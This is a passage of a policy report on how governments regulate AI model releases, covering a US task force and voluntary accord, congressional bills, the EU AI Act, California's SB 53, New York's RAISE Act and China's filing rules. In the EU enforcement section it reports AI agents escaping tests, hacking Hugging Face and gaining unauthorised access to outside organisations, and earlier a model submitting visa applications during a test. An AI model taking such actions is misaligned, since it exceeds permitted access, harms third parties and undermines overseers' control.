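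The administration then formed a task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during a test, when it told AI companies to report and immediately fix any such behaviour. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to gain more power over developers. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports or inadequate fixes, but the accord gives them no way to punish either.

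The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

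### The December deadlines

The accord originally contained no dates. On 3 December the task force and the signatories met and agreed on several. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, represented it at the meeting.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
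| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The last item is a weaker commitment than the rest, because the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

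Deadlines should still help, as the Seoul deadline probably did. Outsiders will be able to ask in January whether each company has named an auditor, but they will find it harder to learn whether the auditor is any good. The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls, so an auditor may at first have little to measure a company against. Each company also chooses its own auditor and presumably pays it, so an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient.

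### Bills in Congress

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, a bill to give the government access to AI models 45 days before release. He used a procedure that lets a single senator block a bill, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The bill's failure is therefore little evidence of how the whole Senate would have voted.

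Cruz had been negotiating a bill with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the draft. Developers of the most advanced models would have a legal duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The draft was in one respect stronger than a right of access, because the government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

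The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by the end of September, and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections. In the House, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian agency. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan thinks AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus".

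Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Democrats will run the committees, so Cruz will no longer decide when the Commerce Committee votes on a bill. But a bill would normally need Trump's signature, and he has opposed federal AI legislation and told companies to police themselves. Democrats may also be less willing than Cruz to override state laws, one of the main benefits the Senate draft offered the industry.

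The companies agreed to the December deadlines a month after the election. The timing fits the theory that industries promise more when a law becomes more likely, but the task force already had its own timetable.

### Cooperation or compulsion?

On one reading of this record, cooperation works well enough without a law. Five leading developers gave officials early access to their models, and testers found weaknesses that Anthropic fixed. When a model worried the White House in June, OpenAI limited the launch within days, whereas Congress failed to pass a bill all year. The restrictions were also brief, which suggests officials were not trying to run the companies.

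On the other reading, companies cooperate because the government can hurt them in other ways. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that developers who stay out of the framework may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. Davis Wright Tremaine raises the possibility of "soft mandates", in which officials use a review to extract concessions. Because the thresholds are classified, officials can also widen the review without telling the public.

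These worries have a basis in recent events. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". The dispute was about military use, not release, but it showed developers what could happen if they refused the government. The export-control directive followed three months later.

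The two readings fit different parts of the record. The testing agreements look like cooperation, because they began in 2024, well before any of these confrontations, and let companies fix problems with little trouble. The changes to actual releases look more like compulsion. Export controls directly caused two of them, and the third followed so soon afterwards that OpenAI could not safely ignore the request. A clearer test would be a developer that openly refused a request and suffered no retaliation, or a government review that found a serious danger and persuaded a company to cancel a launch without any threat. There is no public example of either.

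Compulsion may sometimes be justified, and the June interventions may have been right, but a licensing law would normally set out the standard a model must meet, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. The US News reports that some lawmakers and security experts criticised the June reviews because companies had no formal legal process to rely on. The stalled Senate draft would have given the government more formal power than the executive order does, but it would also have let companies take their case to court.

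A developer at least knows what officials asked of it and can negotiate, but the public cannot tell whether a model on sale passed the government's review, failed it or never went through it.

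## What has changed where release duties became law?

Federal review of AI models in the United States is still voluntary, but the European Union, California and China already impose legal duties on developers when they release a model. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Only the Chinese rules make developers wait for officials before launching a model.

| Law | Start date | Main duties around a release | Can officials block a launch in advance? | Largest fine |
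|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties for general-purpose models) | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Document the model and summarise its training data; test and secure the most capable models | No, but they can restrict or withdraw a model later | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | No | $1 million per violation |
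| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar to California's | No | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| China's generative AI measures | August 2023 | Pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator | Yes | Set by other laws |

### The EU's basic duties

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission, which enforces these duties, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate language, images or video. Models with only about a billion parameters can reach that level.

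The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties the law gives developers. They must keep technical documentation, including test results, and show it to regulators on request. They must tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the material they used for training.

Article 53 requires a developer to publish only one of these documents, the training summary. It covers public and private datasets, material scraped from websites, user data and synthetic data, so it may help authors find out whether a developer used their work. The public learns much less from the Act about how the model did in safety tests, because the results go to officials. The developer still decides when to launch, who gets access and whether to publish the weights.

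### Extra duties for the most capable models

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk that a highly capable model could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The Commission can also add a model trained with fewer calculations if it is as capable as the best ones.

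*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires developers of these models to test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to reduce the systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the models and the computers that hold them.

The threshold closes a gap in the voluntary commitments, which let OpenAI decide for itself that GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier. Under the Act, a company can still argue that a model above the threshold is less capable than the best ones, but the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

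### Where the open-source exemption stops

Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare the documentation for regulators or for companies that build on their models, and those based outside the EU don't need a representative there. All of them still need a copyright policy and a public training summary.

The exemption covers fewer models than many companies call "open source". According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, the developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and instructions for use, and may not charge for the model. The licence may not forbid commercial use or require payment above a certain number of users, but it may forbid specific dangerous uses. Meta's Muse Spark Open would probably not qualify because of its limited commercial terms.

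No licence can exempt a model with systemic risk. When Meta was deciding in September 2026 whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover frontier models. The Act therefore makes it somewhat easier for a developer to publish a small model, but not its best one.

People who adapt an open model usually escape these duties too, because they become responsible as developers only if their changes take more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. This protects small businesses, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power than the threshold.

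### How the code of practice works

The Act describes its duties in general terms. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a more detailed way to meet them. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk.

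The safety chapter turns much of what companies promised in Seoul into a recognised way of complying with the law. A signatory writes a safety framework. Before launching a covered model, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and it launches only if it judges the risks acceptable. The company still sets its own standard for acceptable risk, as under the Seoul commitments, but officials can now question that standard and ask for the evidence behind it.

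Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest. The Commission's list does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot.

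A company that refuses to sign the code must explain how it complies with the Act by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's. The European Commission warns that such a company may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials will know less about what it does. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code.

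A company that refuses to sign therefore faces more paperwork and may lose some goodwill, but the refusal is not in itself an offence. This gives companies a moderate reason to sign, though it did not persuade Meta, which has a large legal staff. Signatories can also withdraw at any time.

### California's vetoed bill and its successor

California first tried to regulate release more directly. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and yearly outside audits. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

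California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and that it could create a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Many developers of open models had also opposed the bill because they feared liability for what others did with their weights.

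Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It does not ban dangerous releases. Its strictest duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and publish any important change within 30 days, according to the National Law Review.

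They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it launches. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of any outside evaluators. Glassman explains in *California's SB 53* that companies can remove trade secrets and security details, but must explain the redactions and keep the original text for five years.

Unlike the Seoul commitments, California's SB 53 sets a timetable for reporting. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use.

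The law protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, which could help more than the fines. Only the state's attorney general can seek those fines (McGuireWoods, 2025), so a member of the public who discovers that a report is missing cannot sue over it.

California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a large company. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year and expects to make $50 million by launching a month early without the required report. The early launch would still be profitable after a $1 million fine. Under the EU's rules, the same company could be fined up to $600 million. However, California can fine a company more than once if it commits several violations, and a company that breaks the law may lose more from lawsuits and lost customers than it pays the state.

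SB 53 also makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. Companies still write these frameworks themselves, and the law gives them a reason to keep the wording vague, because a precise limit is easier to enforce against them.

### New York's law and the threat from Washington

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it. In a memo quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul said the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

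The final version, which Hochul signed in March 2026, drops the ban and closely follows California's law. It applies to developers with over $500 million in revenue. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the main differences concern incidents, penalties, oversight and ownership disclosure. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, which could make the law stricter without another vote.

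Both states considered banning dangerous releases but required disclosure instead. Governors found it easier to require companies to publish their policies than to decide which models were too dangerous to release.

The Trump administration wants to replace such state laws with a single national policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would need a court ruling or an act of Congress. The Senate draft that would have overridden state laws stalled in autumn 2026.

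### Filing before launch in China

China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. A company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, before it offers people in mainland China a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this requirement covers most public chatbots. Regulators can raise objections before they accept a filing, so the filing works much like a licence.

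A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what the company should test. It lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". In one test, people or software check at least 1,000 answers, and 90% of them must be acceptable. The model should refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of permitted ones.

By the end of 2024, Chinese regulators had accepted filings for 302 services. Compulsory review has not stopped the country's companies from launching many products or building some of the world's best open models. But the review mainly tests what a chatbot tells the public. An agency that can check 1,000 answers for banned content may not know how to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

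The rules apply to public services in mainland China. A developer does not appear to need a filing to publish weights for download or to offer its model abroad. The rules therefore control what Chinese users see more than what Chinese developers release to the rest of the world.

### The first months of EU enforcement

For the first year of the AI Act's model duties, the Commission had to rely on companies' cooperation. When Anthropic's Mythos model worried European officials in the spring of 2026, the company offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said requests for information and model access would become mandatory only in August.

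Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that a company can also be fined just for refusing an information request. Withdrawing a model would achieve little if its weights are already public.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The requests therefore reached well beyond the companies that had recently been in the news.

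The hardest case so far involves AI agents that escaped from tests in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had already existed for a year, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers tests.

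Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. The clearest change the new powers have brought is that the regulator could demand a better answer when a voluntary one was inadequate.

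By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing their replies. It had not announced a fine against any developer under the Act's model rules. (An investigation that began in January 2026 into sexualised images made with xAI's Grok falls under a different EU law.)

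Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life starts with its first large training run, and developers of the riskiest models should manage dangers from then on. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so judges may have to decide whether the Act covers such tests. If the companies win, the EU could still regulate a model's release but would have less power over dangerous tests before it.

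### Can the AI Office check what it is told?

The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). It had about one compliance official for each company that received the first requests. The Commission has asked for 38 more people, but needs approval in the 2027 budget.

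An open letter from campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. The letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, a legal duty could depend on unverified claims, as the voluntary reports do, although a company caught lying would face a fine.

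Enforcement could also be slow. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and a draft procedure would let six kinds of investigative step restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This would make it harder for a company to escape a fine by delaying, but a fine several years after a launch does little for people who used the model in the meantime.

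Political pressure may also discourage the Commission, because most of the developers it would need to investigate are American. When it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

### An alleged breach in California

The clearest public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog, said OpenAI had broken its own framework. OpenAI had rated a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework then required safeguards against the model acting against OpenAI's wishes, and that OpenAI had launched it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that the safeguards applied only if such a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it was confident it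 had complied with the law.

California's attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case over the accusation. A year earlier, the dispute would have been about whether OpenAI had broken a voluntary commitment, but now OpenAI had to defend its reading of its own framework on legal grounds. It also had a reason to clarify the framework, and perhaps to make it less demanding.

The public knows little about how companies have used the incident reporting system. According to ZwillGen, the state's first yearly summary is due from January 2027 and will give only anonymous totals. Outsiders may therefore still not learn whether a particular company reported an incident on time.

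### Do companies disclose more now?

No study has compared the same companies' disclosures before and after these duties applied. The Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 cannot show whether the duties changed disclosure, because its criteria changed that year. Developers have until August 2027 to make models launched before August 2025 comply with the AI Act, so a missing document for an older model may be legal.

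SB 53 should make the least difference to companies that already published a lot. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all had safety frameworks before California required them. Anthropic published a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. Two months later, it dropped from its voluntary policy a promise to pause that went further than the law.

The law should matter more for late reports. A large developer that publishes its report weeks after launch, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI did with Grok 4, could now face a fine if the model is above California's threshold.

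The effect may be different for Mistral, which had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. It signed the EU's code, which requires a framework for any model with systemic risk, and this may get it to write one where its voluntary promise did not. Regulators would receive the framework, but the public might see only a summary or nothing at all.

### Have the laws kept models off the market?

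Companies have withheld AI products from Europe, but the best-known cases began before the AI Act's model duties applied. Privacy concerns delayed the EU launch of Google's Bard chatbot until July 2023, about four months after its American debut. In 2024 Meta withheld the Llama models that could process images, blaming unpredictable European regulation. Its main dispute was over training on Europeans' data, which is a matter of privacy law.

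No major developer has publicly said that it cancelled a launch because of the AI Act's model duties. A company could delay a European launch without saying why, but the duties are mostly paperwork and testing that leading developers already do for their best models. The duties are more likely to deter a small foreign developer with few customers and no lawyers in Europe.

China's filing rule has had a more visible effect. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, after regulators had cleared it and two weeks after the rules took effect. Apple launched its AI features in the United States in October 2024 and was still waiting to offer them in mainland China in mid-2025. A government that can refuse permission can delay a product for months, whether or not safety is the reason.

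By early December 2026, the EU had been able to enforce its model duties for four months, and California's law had been in effect for eleven. Under the American law on clinical trials, officials had to wait far longer than that before they could fine anyone. The absence of fines against AI developers is therefore weak evidence either that they are obeying the law or that regulators won't enforce it.
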